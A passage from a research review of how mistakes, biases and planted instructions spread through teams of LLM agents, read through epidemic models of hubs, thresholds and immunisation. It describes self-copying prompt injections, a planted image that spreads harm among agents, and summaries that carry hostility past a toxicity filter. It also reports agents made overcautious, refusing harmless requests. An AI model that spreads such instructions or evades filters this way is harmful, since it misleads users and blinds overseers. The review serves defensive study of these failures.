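Splitting the file also helps. If A, B and C share one file while C, D and E share another, λ₁ falls from 4 to 2.56. If C also resists the mistake, only two pairs remain, and λ₁ falls to 1. Designers have mostly moved in the opposite direction. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes how early teams gave each agent its own memory and relied on messages, while later systems adopted central stores to avoid duplicated work. The survey lists clutter, conflicting writes and a lack of access control among the problems that followed.

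Even without a common file, agents differ in how widely others read them. In the shared-file experiment that gave an R of 1.3 to 2.1, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that 53% of infected agents infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run.

### When a few members have most of the links

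*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) analysed records of 814 computer viruses from February 1996 to March 2000. Typical strains infected only a tiny share of computers, yet they survived for 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. In the standard model, a virus could persist at such low levels only if its infection rate was just above the epidemic threshold, which was hard to believe of every virus.

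They explained it by the shape of the network. On the internet most machines have few links and a few have enormous numbers. In what physicists call a scale-free network, the share of members with k links falls off as a power of k, typically between k⁻² and k⁻³. For an uneven network whose links are otherwise random, the threshold is

β/γ = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ the average of its square. Squaring gives the best-connected members great weight. They are more likely to catch an infection, because more links lead to them, and they then pass it to more others. In a scale-free network ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold shrinks towards zero and even a feeble virus can persist. But a feeble virus survives mainly around the hubs and infects very few machines overall, as the records showed.

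In a team of 1,000 agents with four links each, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If instead 980 agents have three links and 20 have 53, the average is still four, but ⟨k²⟩ rises to 65 and the threshold falls to about 0.06. A belief that spreads at a rate of 0.125, half the first team's threshold, has an R of 0.5 in that team and about 2 in the uneven one.

Teams are finite, and in the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, the threshold falls slowly with size, as 1/ln(N). *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) found that the result also depends on the type of infection. SIR epidemics keep a threshold above zero on networks that are only moderately uneven, while for SIS epidemics on fixed networks it vanishes even there. The star network suggests why, since a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting each other only if recovery leaves them susceptible. Agents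 that reload the same notes every morning fit the SIS model, so hubs are probably more dangerous for them than for people exposed to a disease like measles, which usually leaves them immune.

### Whom to protect

The herd-immunity threshold of 1 − 1/R applies when an operator protects agents at random. In the uneven team with an R of 2, the operator would have to protect about half of the 1,000 agents. Protecting the 20 hubs instead, which are 2% of the team, leaves 980 agents with at most three links each and puts R below 0.4.

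Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated SIS epidemics to compare immunising members at random with immunising the best-connected first. On a network where members had similar numbers of links, the infection died out once about 38% were immunised with either method. On a scale-free network, immunising the hubs first stopped it at about 16%, while random immunisation in a large enough network failed at any level short of 100%. On a map of part of the internet, immunising a random quarter of the 6,313 nodes cut the number of infections by less than half.

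Finding the hubs requires a map of the network, which health services rarely have. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed a method that needs no map, called acquaintance immunisation. A health worker picks people at random, asks each to name a random contact, and vaccinates the contact. Someone with 50 contacts is 50 times as likely to be named as someone with one. In the team of 1,000, a randomly chosen agent is a hub 2% of the time, but a random contact of that agent is a hub 26% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the method stops an epidemic on typical scale-free networks after immunising about 25% of members, whereas random immunisation must reach nearly everyone. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) confirms that acquaintance immunisation needs more vaccine than immunising the hubs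 directly.

The trick could be useful in a system such as OpenClaw, where nobody sees all the links. An operator with complete logs doesn't need it, because the logs show which agents and files others read most.

Prakash and colleagues warn that a focus on hubs can miss members with few links who bridge separate groups. They expect that immunising such a bridge can lower λ₁ considerably, but sometimes the drop is small. Suppose there are two groups of five agents, with every agent linked to all the others in its group, and the groups are connected only by an eleventh agent that exchanges notes with one member of each. Removing that agent lowers λ₁ only from 4.11 to 4. A mistake would still spread through the group where it began, but it could no longer reach the other one. Operators should therefore start with the hubs to prevent outbreaks, and also look for bridges if they want to limit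 the damage.

### How many links a team needs

Links between agents spread mistakes, but they also let agents compare answers, so a team with no links isn't necessarily the safest. Niu and colleagues worked out when a team can have enough links to be accurate without having so many that errors multiply.

In this mathematical model, each agent forms its own opinion, receives one from each of its k neighbours, and follows the majority. Every opinion is independent and has the same probability of being correct. If that probability is 65%, an agent with two neighbours is right 72% of the time and an agent with four is right 76% of the time. A single neighbour doesn't improve accuracy, because the agent has to settle every disagreement with a coin flip. To reach 90%, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. This requirement is called the minimum-degree condition, and k* is the minimum number of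 neighbours, here 16.

The invasion condition says when errors multiply. Let τ be the number of exposures that a carrier sends along each link before it recovers, and q the chance that an exposure produces a new carrier, after allowing for agents that already hold a correction. Then R = qτλ₁. The largest eigenvalue is never smaller than the average number of neighbours, so in any team that meets the accuracy target

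R ≥ qτk*

If qτk* is 1 or more, no arrangement of links is both accurate enough and safe. If it is below 1, a network in which every agent has exactly k* neighbours meets both conditions, if one exists, and no other sufficiently accurate network has a lower R. Hubs increase R because they raise λ₁ above the average number of neighbours. When every agent has the same number of neighbours, k, the acceptable range is k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ).

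In their example of 32 agents, τ is 0.12 and the accuracy target requires 16 neighbours. If one exposure in six produces a carrier, any number of links is safe. At one in three, each agent can have between 16 and 24 neighbours. At two in three, errors multiply once agents have more than 12 neighbours, so no network can be both safe and accurate enough. Checks that make agents harder to mislead allow more links, because halving q doubles the number of neighbours an agent can safely have.

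The accuracy estimate is optimistic because the formula assumes that agents' opinions are independent. If all 17 opinions came from the same web page, the majority would be right 65% of the time, no better than one agent alone. Agents also stop being independent when they read each other's work. *The Interaction Tax* reports that different models reached a consensus as soon as they saw each other's answers, and that on open-ended tasks the first round of interaction made solutions worse 57% of the time. But on problems with clear rules, criticism from other agents raised success from 0% to between 47% and 73%. So extra links are most useful when agents can check what they receive, and letting agents work alone before they share preserves some of their independence.

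### When extra links stop mattering

The result also depends on how adding a link affects the existing ones. Niu and colleagues consider an alternative in which every carrier divides a fixed number of exposures, b, among its neighbours, so an agent with 20 neighbours reaches each one half as often as it would with 10. They prove that R then equals qb for every network, sparse or dense, even or uneven, as long as each agent has someone to send to and all agents are equally easy to mislead.

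A notes file that loads in every session does not work like this, because existing readers still see all of it when a new one joins. A database that shows each agent only five entries per task is closer to the fixed budget, although the limit applies to the reader. If every agent receives b exposures in total, split among however many writers there are, R is again qb. A cap on retrieval can therefore stop R from rising as a team grows, unless the search keeps returning the same few entries.

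Even with R fixed, the shape of the network affects how far an error spreads. In simulations with a fixed budget and an R of 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak varied from 16% to 28% depending on the number of neighbours.

Their experiment with grok-4.3 used the other rule, under which each extra link adds exposures. The planted answer misled more agents at the first step in the complete network than in the ring, where each agent had two neighbours, on 24 of the 36 questions, and it misled fewer on none. On the 12 questions that they followed to the end, the false answer reached 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% when each agent had four or five neighbours. The spread levelled off because no agents were left that the answer could mislead, so the experiment cannot show what further links would do in a team that is more easily misled. The experiment supports the claim that extra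 links spread false answers further, but Niu and colleagues did not measure whether those links also made agents more accurate, so that side of the trade-off still rests on a calculation.

### Overturning a settled convention

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies much larger populations, of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The agents play the naming game, in which two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Running a language model for every meeting would have cost too much, so the researchers used tables of how four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) respond to every possible memory. They tested 11 pairs of words on four networks: one where every agent is connected to every other, one where the number of neighbours varies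 widely, one where it varies little, and one where every agent has exactly four.

Agents in sparse networks were slow to agree. With QwQ, agents that had four neighbours took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to settle on a word as fully connected agents, while those with 16 neighbours took at most 1.8 times as long. The same tendency appeared with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but not consistently with Llama. If corrections spread in the same way as conventions, a team that removes connections to contain mistakes will also be slower to adopt corrections.

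The researchers then let 10,000 agents settle on one word and introduced committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. On the very uneven network, the median share across models and word pairs was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they occupied random positions, and 35% when they occupied the positions with the fewest links. The averages were 9%, 21% and 37%. Apart from ties, the order was the same for every model and word pair, but the advantage of occupying the hubs varied in size.

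These results agree with the epidemic models on hubs but point the other way on the number of links. With Phi-4, it took 29% of agents to overturn the population's preferred word in the fully connected network, but only 13% when each agent had four neighbours. GPT-4o showed a smaller difference in the same direction. With Llama, it took more agents in the sparse network (31%) than in the fully connected one (24%).

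Complex contagion probably explains the Phi-4 and GPT-4o results. Agents averaged the same number of meetings in every network, which resembles the fixed budget under which density should not affect R. But an agent with a memory of five meetings usually needs several exposures before it switches. In a fully connected population with 13% committed agents, every agent meets a committed one in about 13% of its meetings. When each agent has four fixed neighbours, about one agent in twelve has at least two committed neighbours. Agents in that position can switch first and then help to convert others. Passaro and colleagues point out that if neighbours changed before every meeting, the four-neighbour network would behave exactly like the fully connected one.

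The agents had nothing to check a convention against, because a convention has no right answer. A false claim about a payment test might be easier to resist, since agents could check it. An uncorrected line in a notes file still resembles a committed agent at a hub, because every reader gets the same claim no matter how much evidence has built up against it.

### Working teams and the eigenvalue

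Tests on teams that carry out tasks support part of the theory. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly spread throughout teams with many links or a central agent, and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. An epidemic model reproduced how errors built up over time, but the researchers fitted its infection and recovery rates separately for each network shape, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct advance prediction would be.

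*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found that the chain had the lowest λ₁ (largest eigenvalue) of the network shapes it studied, so it should have been the most stable. But over 100 trials, the chain accumulated about twice as much error as the star or the mesh, in which all agents communicate with each other. The paper's explanation is that λ₁ describes how an existing error multiplies, while most of the error in these tasks came from small random deviations that each agent added as it passed the work along. A long chain may therefore limit the spread of a planted instruction but still garble an ordinary summary.

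The shape of a team also determines which agents see enough to notice a problem. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave teams harmful requests and measured how often the teams completed them. They studied misuse by a user, not the spread of beliefs. With GPT-4o on web-browsing tasks, a star completed 31% of the harmful requests, a chain 16% and a mesh 7%. Agents in the mesh could see the whole request and refuse it, while those around the star's centre received only single steps. On coding tasks, the chain completed the most (42.5%), followed by the mesh (20.6%) and the star (17.5%). Links that carry mistakes can also carry the context an agent needs to recognise one, and the eigenvalue does not account for this.

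In the same tests, sharing the full record of everyone's actions and reasoning had no consistent effect on safety. On coding tasks, it raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and lowered them from 20.6% to 15% in the mesh. Sharing could help a lot with ordinary work. The browsing mesh completed 34 of 42 harmless tasks with private memories and 41 with shared ones, while harmful completions rose from 7% to 8%. Keeping those memories private as a precaution would have reduced the team's useful output by about a sixth, with almost no gain in safety.

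### What security measures cost

Earlier studies had found that less sharing slows an attack. In *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), self-copying instructions succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the message history.

An operator can also leave the links in place and make the agents more suspicious. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the resulting trade-off between security and cooperation using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent an instruction meant to make the team wreck the laboratory, and counted the runs in which the attack failed. In a separate test, they gave agents unusual but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted. The figures are averages over five OpenAI models.

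| Defence | Runs in which the attack failed | Harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Told to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Told to be wary and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing an attack | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Written warnings made the agents distrust colleagues in general. With the warnings, one version of GPT-4o accepted 17% of harmless requests, down from 92%. In the formula R = w × r × a, the warnings lowered a, the chance of adoption, for good entries as well as bad ones. The team therefore lost much of the benefit of sharing even though it kept all its links.

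The false memories, which the researchers call vaccines, did much better. Agents given a memory of refusing an attack and warning their colleagues resisted more attacks on average and stayed as cooperative as before. An example may show an agent what to refuse more precisely than a general warning does. But the evidence is thin, with 36 runs for each model and defence, and the results varied by model. The memory of a simple refusal did not help GPT-4o mini, which failed in half of its runs with or without it. Accepting an odd request is also only a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues suggest that future tests measure how well the whole team works.

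## Experiments without an attacker: false lessons, biased records and collective false memories

Agent A wrote its note about the payment test in good faith. Tests with hostile instructions show little about how agents treat an honest mistake, or a note that was right for the agent that wrote it. Several experiments from 2026 cover these cases. In most of them, nobody tries to mislead the agents. In two, researchers script some agents to argue for a falsehood, but only to see what the other agents come to believe and repeat. Most of the experiments estimate only *a*, the chance of adoption at each exposure.

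### A rule that suits only one user

Suppose a hospital analyst asks an agent for the three most frequent procedures, counting each procedure once per patient. The agent writes a database query that follows this rule and saves it. A colleague then asks for the three most frequent procedures, meaning that every occurrence should count, but the agent reuses the saved query and returns the wrong list.

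Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They wrote 34 such rules by hand, each reasonable for the user who introduced it, and paired each rule with up to three tasks from other users. They kept only tasks that GPT-4o completed correctly without the first user's entry. They then ran each pair three times with the entry added and counted how often it changed the result.

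They distinguish three types of contamination. Semantic contamination changes what a term means, as when "last year" comes to mean the past 12 months instead of the calendar year. Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result, for example by rounding costs or reporting a count only as "zero" or "nonzero". Procedural contamination changes the method, as in the hospital procedures example.

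The tests covered two ways of sharing. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital records. It has a shared memory bank of past questions, background knowledge and solution code, and retrieves the four entries most similar to each new question. Yang and colleagues ran it on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. In MURMUR, a simulated workplace on the messaging service Slack, the agent sees the whole history of everyone's conversations. The table shows the proportion of runs that the first user's entry changed, before and after a cleaning step.

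| Shared record | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory bank, MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| Memory bank, eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack conversations | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

Without cleaning, the entry changed 57% to 71% of runs. The rate would probably be lower in a working team, because the experiment's memory bank held only five entries, the agent retrieved four of them, and the researchers worded the paired questions similarly. In a bank of thousands of entries, many agents would never retrieve the one that could mislead them.

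Some of the Slack rules also sounded as if they applied to everyone. One user told the agent that "our workspace" reserves the #general channel for official announcements and told it never to post anything else there. If the agent later keeps a colleague's survey out of #general, it is arguably following instructions. It cannot tell whether the first user had the authority to set rules for the whole workspace.

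Users would have missed most of the errors. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, a more complicated database, the figure was 59%. Altered queries crashed more often there, so in the remaining failures the agent gave no answer and users could at least see that something was wrong.

### Cleaning entries on the way in

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o do the cleaning step by rewriting each interaction before it entered the shared record. They told it to keep the task and the facts, remove anything specific to one user, and store nothing if it could not separate the two. This nearly solved the problem in the Slack workspace, because the rule existed there only as a sentence in a conversation.

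The memory bank also stores code, which the cleaning step mostly left unchanged. One user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. The cleaning step deleted the user's remark and kept the code. A later user who asked for the plain change got 26 instead of −1.

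In that case, cleaning also removed the only clue to why the code was unusual. A reader of the original entry could have seen that the code was for someone who wanted a magnitude, but the cleaned entry looked like a general solution. Although cleaning reduced contamination overall, the remaining contamination was harder to recognise.

Procedural rules were the hardest to remove from the memory bank. A better cleaner could delete a rounding rule, which is a single function call, but a counting method shapes the whole query. Yang and colleagues think the agent also copied stored code more often on MIMIC-III, where many queries combine three or more tables. Each cell of the table is based on only three to seven rules, so differences between single cells may be due to chance. The researchers also did not measure how much useful memory the cleaning removed.

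### Bias without a false statement

A record can bias later agents even if everything in it is true. If whoever grades an agent's work prefers long answers, long answers enter the memory as examples of success, and later agents imitate them. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested this with open-ended questions. A first agent wrote four answers to each question, and the answer with the highest grade went into memory. One grader was neutral, while another gave a bonus for length or for phrases that claim authority, such as "studies show". A second agent then answered new questions using either the biased memory or the neutral one.

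Liu's measure of the effect is

Γ = W₁(scores with the biased memory, scores with the neutral memory)

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which someone would have to shift the scores in one set to turn it into the other. If the scores were 1, 2 and 3 with one memory and 3, 4 and 5 with the other, Γ would be 2. If the two sets were identical, it would be 0.

For length bias, Γ was 13.18 with the model DeepSeek-Chat (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10), even though Liu merged the records without losing information. Biased records alone can therefore influence a later agent, however well the memory system consolidates them. When a language model summarised the records instead, Γ fell by about 85% to 2.03, presumably because summaries are short. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because the graders score answers from 0 to 1 before the bonus, and a distance of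 13 makes little sense on that scale. If Γ counts words, the second agent's answers changed by about 13 words, compared with stored answers of almost 300 words.

Liu states that the spread of authority bias is not a confirmed finding. Γ was 0.00 in all 15 controlled runs, which tested five configurations three times each, including one with factual tasks. The paper's abstract reports this result alongside a Γ of 11.45, but the 11.45 should carry no weight because it came from one exploratory run with factual questions and a procedure that Liu later dropped.

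The zeros don't prove much either. In the runs with ordinary questions, Liu found that candidate answers scored about the same however many authority phrases they contained. If the grader had no real preference for these phrases, the "biased" memory may have held much the same answers as the neutral one, and so had no bias to pass on.

Liu also reports a Γ of 0.00 for length bias with two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the second from a single run), and concludes that they are immune. They may well be more resistant, but different examples would normally change the length of at least a few answers, so an exact zero may be due more to the set-up than to the models.

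The paper's claim of "no observed safe threshold" comes from varying the share of biased records. For length bias, Γ was 1.2 when 20% of the records were biased, 3.8 at 40%, 6.1 at 60%, 7.9 at 80% and 9.7 at 100%. Liu tested no share below 20%, so the claim means only that 20% was enough to have an effect. A straight line through the first two points reaches zero at about 11%, so the results are compatible with a safe level of around one record in ten. The value at 20% is also weak evidence by itself. Γ is a distance and cannot be negative, so chance differences push it above zero, and Liu reports no margin of error for this value.

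### Summaries that pass the filter

Consolidation can also hide a problem from the software meant to catch it. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions that started from 200 different posts. They ran each discussion twice, telling the first agent to reply with hostility in one version and constructively in the other. Everything else was the same, including the neutral instructions to the later agents. Each later agent ran on GPT-4o mini and saw the message it was answering and a running summary of the discussion.

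The toxicity classifier Detoxify scored every text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxic content. All the summaries scored below that, averaging 0.085 for the hostile discussions and 0.001 for the constructive ones. Yet the messages that agents wrote after reading them averaged 0.141 in the hostile discussions and 0.001 in the constructive ones. Wang and colleagues call this "memory laundering". A summary might mention that the discussion "has become heated", which contains no insult but still makes a sharp reply more likely.

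Part of the difference of 0.140 could come from the message each agent was answering, which might be hostile. When agents saw only the summary, the difference was 0.097. But a second measure, the average rise in toxicity across all later messages, was only 0.012 in that condition. Since every summary passed the filter, the two measures should cover nearly the same messages, and the paper doesn't explain why one is eight times the other. The effect also depends on the model. With Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, even though agents could see the message they were answering. Harmless-looking summaries plausibly pass on hostility, but how strongly is uncertain.

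Cleaning worked much better before the summariser read the messages than after. With GPT-4o mini, rewriting the finished summaries reduced the difference only from 0.140 to 0.086. Removing hostile messages beforehand reduced it to 0.0004, and rewriting those messages worked about as well. An insult is much easier for a filter to detect before the summariser turns it into a remark about the mood.

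A summary also leaves out where the mood came from. A reader who learns that a discussion is heated cannot see that one participant insulted everyone while the others stayed polite. The researchers did not test whether naming that participant would have helped, although provenance tags are meant to keep this kind of information.

### How a group comes to share a false memory

Nelson Mandela served as president of South Africa from 1994 to 1999 and died in 2013, but many people remember him dying in prison in the 1980s. False memories that many people share are called the Mandela effect, and two studies have looked for it in groups of agents.

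Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, put 4,838 multiple-choice questions to 13 models. Each model first answered alone, then saw a scripted discussion in which other agents argued for the most plausible wrong answer. In one version, the model answered again straight away. In the other, the system condensed the discussion into a short summary, and the model answered alone with only that summary as background. Xu and colleagues counted how many initially correct answers became wrong.

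| Model | Right answers lost straight after the discussion | Right answers lost with only the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

Agreement among peers was enough to make every model abandon some correct answers. The summary weakened the effect in 12 of the 13 models, but most of the false answers usually remained. Only Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary than with the discussion itself.

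In a second set of tests, the scripted agents played different roles. One introduced the error, others added details, agreed or posed as an expert, and a doubter eventually accepted it. This strengthened the immediate effect in nine of the 13 models. For GPT-5, the paper reports that the share of right answers lost fell from 31% to 1.67% once the model had only the summary. The 1.67% is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. GPT-5 got 18% of the questions wrong when it worked alone, so losing 1.67% of its right answers would raise its error rate to 19% at most, but the paper gives 39% for the same condition. Several other models have the same mismatch, but the figures in the table above, which come from the simpler discussions, do not.

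Adding peers increased their influence only up to a point. In the simple discussions, the effect grew until there were about seven peers. When the peers played roles, it peaked at six, and with nine or more the models made fewer errors than they did alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that so much coordinated agreement looked staged.

### When the record matters more than the conversation

The other study adds a written record that agents can search. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed one scripted agent, the fabricator, among five honest ones. In each of ten rounds, the agents read their neighbours' messages, searched a shared collection of web pages and updated their private notes. The fabricator published an article supporting a false claim, and so did any honest agent that had accepted it. The 540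 claims all concerned invented things, such as a new Xiaomi wristband and the largest prime number.

When the researchers simply asked the models about these claims, the models accepted between 0% and 9% of them. After ten rounds, between 34% and 96% of honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The average was 35% for Claude Sonnet 5, 40% for Claude Opus 5, 50% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for Qwen3-32B. Within the Qwen family, the 32-billion-parameter model accepted the claims more often than the 8-billion-parameter model, so a larger size alone does not protect a model.

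The false claims spread mainly through the shared pages. In tests with Qwen3-8B, 85% of agents accepted the claims when they could only search the pages, 28% when they could only talk, and 7% when they had only their private notes. Articles by honest agents made little difference, since acceptance was 83% when only the fabricator could publish and 84% in the main experiment. Most agents seem to have picked up the belief from the fabricator's articles and not from each other, so the experiment is better evidence that one persistent source can reach many agents than that a belief passes from agent to agent.

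A single exposure was usually enough for Qwen3-8B, which accepted 88% of claims when one of ten search results supported them and at least 98% when five or more did. Stronger models sometimes waited for a second source, as in a complex contagion, and then misjudged it. In one run, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 considered the claim that Amazon has a drone research division called Project Bindweed. It found one article, noted that no other source mentioned the name, and stayed undecided. A round later it found two articles, declared that "two independent sources" now confirmed the claim, and published a third. Other agents had written both articles, and one was the fabricator's original. Agent C could make the same mistake with the two lines in the shop's notes file.

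Some of these claims were reasonable to believe. A person who read an article about a new wristband would probably believe it too, and the agents had no way to check with Xiaomi. Yu and colleagues sorted the claims by plausibility, and on average four Qwen models accepted 98% of the most plausible ones, but also 82% of the impossible ones, such as the claim about the largest prime, which Euclid's proof rules out. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, given that same claim, cited the proof and rejected the article.

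### How long it lasts, and what corrects it

To find out whether a false belief would persist without its source, Yu and colleagues removed the fabricator at round five and let the honest agents continue. By round ten, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both AI models. The fabricator's articles were still searchable, so the models of infection through a reservoir would predict this result. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the agents' notes would have sustained the belief without the articles. The belief also affected later work. When the researchers asked for three recommendations, such as three wristbands, the invented item appeared in 13% to 76% of the answers, depending on the AI model.

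They tried four remedies with Qwen3-8B. The first two applied from the start, and the other two began at round six, after the fabricator had gone.

| Remedy | Honest agents who accepted the claim |
| --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% |
| Label the genuine pages as official sources | 83.4% |
| Remind agents to judge independently | 79.7% |
| Add an article that refutes the claim | 57.1% |
| Send every agent a correction | 27.8% |

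A direct correction reaches every agent, whereas a refutation reaches an agent only if it is one of the three search results. That probably explains much of the gap between them. But someone must know that the claim is false before they can send a correction. The correction was just another message, headed "Platform Fact-Check Notice", and an agent that trusts such a notice without checking it might also trust a mistaken one.

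Reminders worked much better in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. One prompt told agents to settle on an answer from their own knowledge first and to justify any change. With GPT-4o, this reduced the share of right answers lost in the simple discussions from 46% to 18%. Telling agents to examine how the others were trying to persuade them reduced it to 27%. The two studies used different models, but they also used different kinds of questions. Xu and colleagues counted only questions that the agent had already answered correctly alone, so it had relevant knowledge to rely on. An agent has no such knowledge about a product that doesn't exist. A reminder to think independently is therefore likely to help only when the agent has independent evidence or can get some, as agent B could by running the payment test.

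Training agents to resist bad advice can also make them reject good advice, just as the written warnings made agents reject harmless requests. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting a misleading group, and the share of its right answers that it abandoned when facing the group with assigned roles fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the group argued for the correct answer, the model abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone. After training on a mixture of resisting bad advice and accepting good advice, it abandoned 21.5% of its right answers with a misleading group and 1.1% with a helpful one.

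### Errors that feed on praise

An agent that stores its own mistaken answers might get steadily worse. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine models. Each agent had its own memory, so the results apply only indirectly to shared memory. The memory mixed sound and misleading advice on matters such as health and money. The agent answered three rounds of related questions, and after each round its answer went into the memory.

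Averaged over the models, 76% of the answers were unsafe in the first round and 75% in the third, so storing unsafe answers did not by itself produce more of them. But when a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution, and those reactions were also stored in memory, the unsafe share rose from 76% to 86%. This result matters for any shared memory that promotes entries after they appear to succeed.

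The memory caused much of the harm on these questions. Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 51% of the first-round questions without memory and 85% with it. On a second set of tasks, in which agents used tools such as email, the model failed about as often without memory (78%) as with it (77%), so memory does not explain those failures.

Letting agents repair their memory helped more than telling them to be careful. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67% of first-round answers to the advice questions were unsafe. Safety instructions lowered this to 46%, and tools for looking up a claim and correcting the stored entry lowered it to 19%. In a shared store, one agent's correction would protect every agent that later read the entry, but an agent that mistakenly changed an accurate entry would mislead them all.

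### Does consolidation correct errors or fix them in place?

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) makes the strongest case against consolidation. In a test where tasks arrived one after another, agents that kept full records of their earlier attempts reached 76.6% accuracy. Agents whose memory system distilled lessons and only added new ones reached 50.0%, and those whose system also rewrote old lessons reached 43.2%. The summariser grouped unrelated attempts together and drew rules that were too general, and each rewrite built on the errors of the last. Consolidation produced these false lessons even though nobody had put anything false into the memory.

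Liu objects that faulty consolidation cannot be the whole problem, because biased records influence later agents even when they are merged without error. The two findings are compatible. A summariser works from the text of the entries and has no special access to the facts behind them, so what happens to an error depends largely on how it is worded. Length bias shrank because summaries are shorter. Phrases that claim authority rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per 100 words because the summariser kept them along with the main points. In Wang and colleagues' simulated discussions, the insults disappeared but some of the hostility remained.

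False answers became less common after summarising in most of the models Xu and colleagues tested. This may be because a short summary is less persuasive than a full discussion, so a model that already knows the right answer can return to it. A later agent could likewise reject the note "the payment test is broken" if it had good reason to believe otherwise. A model has no such knowledge about a rule hidden in code or a product that nobody has heard of, and errors about these were among those that spread most easily.

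None of the experiments gave the summariser independent evidence, such as logs from other sessions, so they barely tested whether consolidation can correct mistakes.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Almost none of these experiments follow a mistake beyond its first reader. Yang and colleagues measured one step, from a stored record to the next agent, as did Liu. Yu and colleagues ran ten rounds, but every agent could find the fabricator's articles directly. A high adoption rate in such a test therefore does not show that R is above 1.

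The agents also had few ways to find out that they were wrong. A coding agent can run tests, read logs or get complaints from users, which should make some false lessons easier to stop than these results suggest. But the experiments also leave out most of the ways a mistake can produce evidence that seems to support it. For example, no agent removed a check and then took the lack of failures as proof that the check was unnecessary.

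The researchers, or agents following their script, also wrote most of the misleading material, and who wrote it seems to matter a great deal. When Qwen3-8B played the fabricator, 10% of honest agents based on Claude Opus 5 accepted its claims, compared with 47% when the fabricator was also Claude Opus 5. This comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a sample of 100 claims and the second from nearly all 540. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, with acceptance rising from 65% when the fabricator was also Llama 3.1 8B to 81% when it was Qwen3-8B. In a real team, false lessons often come from another copy of the reader's own model, describing something that actually happened to it.

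## Experiments with planted instructions

Agent A's note about the payment test spread because agent B happened to repeat it. An attacker can make copying more likely by planting an instruction for every agent that reads it to include it in whatever that agent writes next. Security researchers call an instruction hidden in what an agent reads a "prompt injection". A prompt injection that agents copy in this way could in principle spread through a whole population after a single agent reads it.

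### The first self-copying attacks

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave an altered image to one of 256 agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, which reads images as well as text, and each kept an album of recent images. In every round the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the image. The researchers had altered the planted image so that agents tended to pick it and to behave harmfully when they saw it. Within 24 rounds, almost all the agents had behaved harmfully.

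The paper is better known for a simulation with a million agents. Its opening figure shows a single agent receiving the image, but that run began with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. According to the researchers' formula, starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds. The claim that the image can spread from a single agent is therefore plausible, but they didn't test it at that scale.

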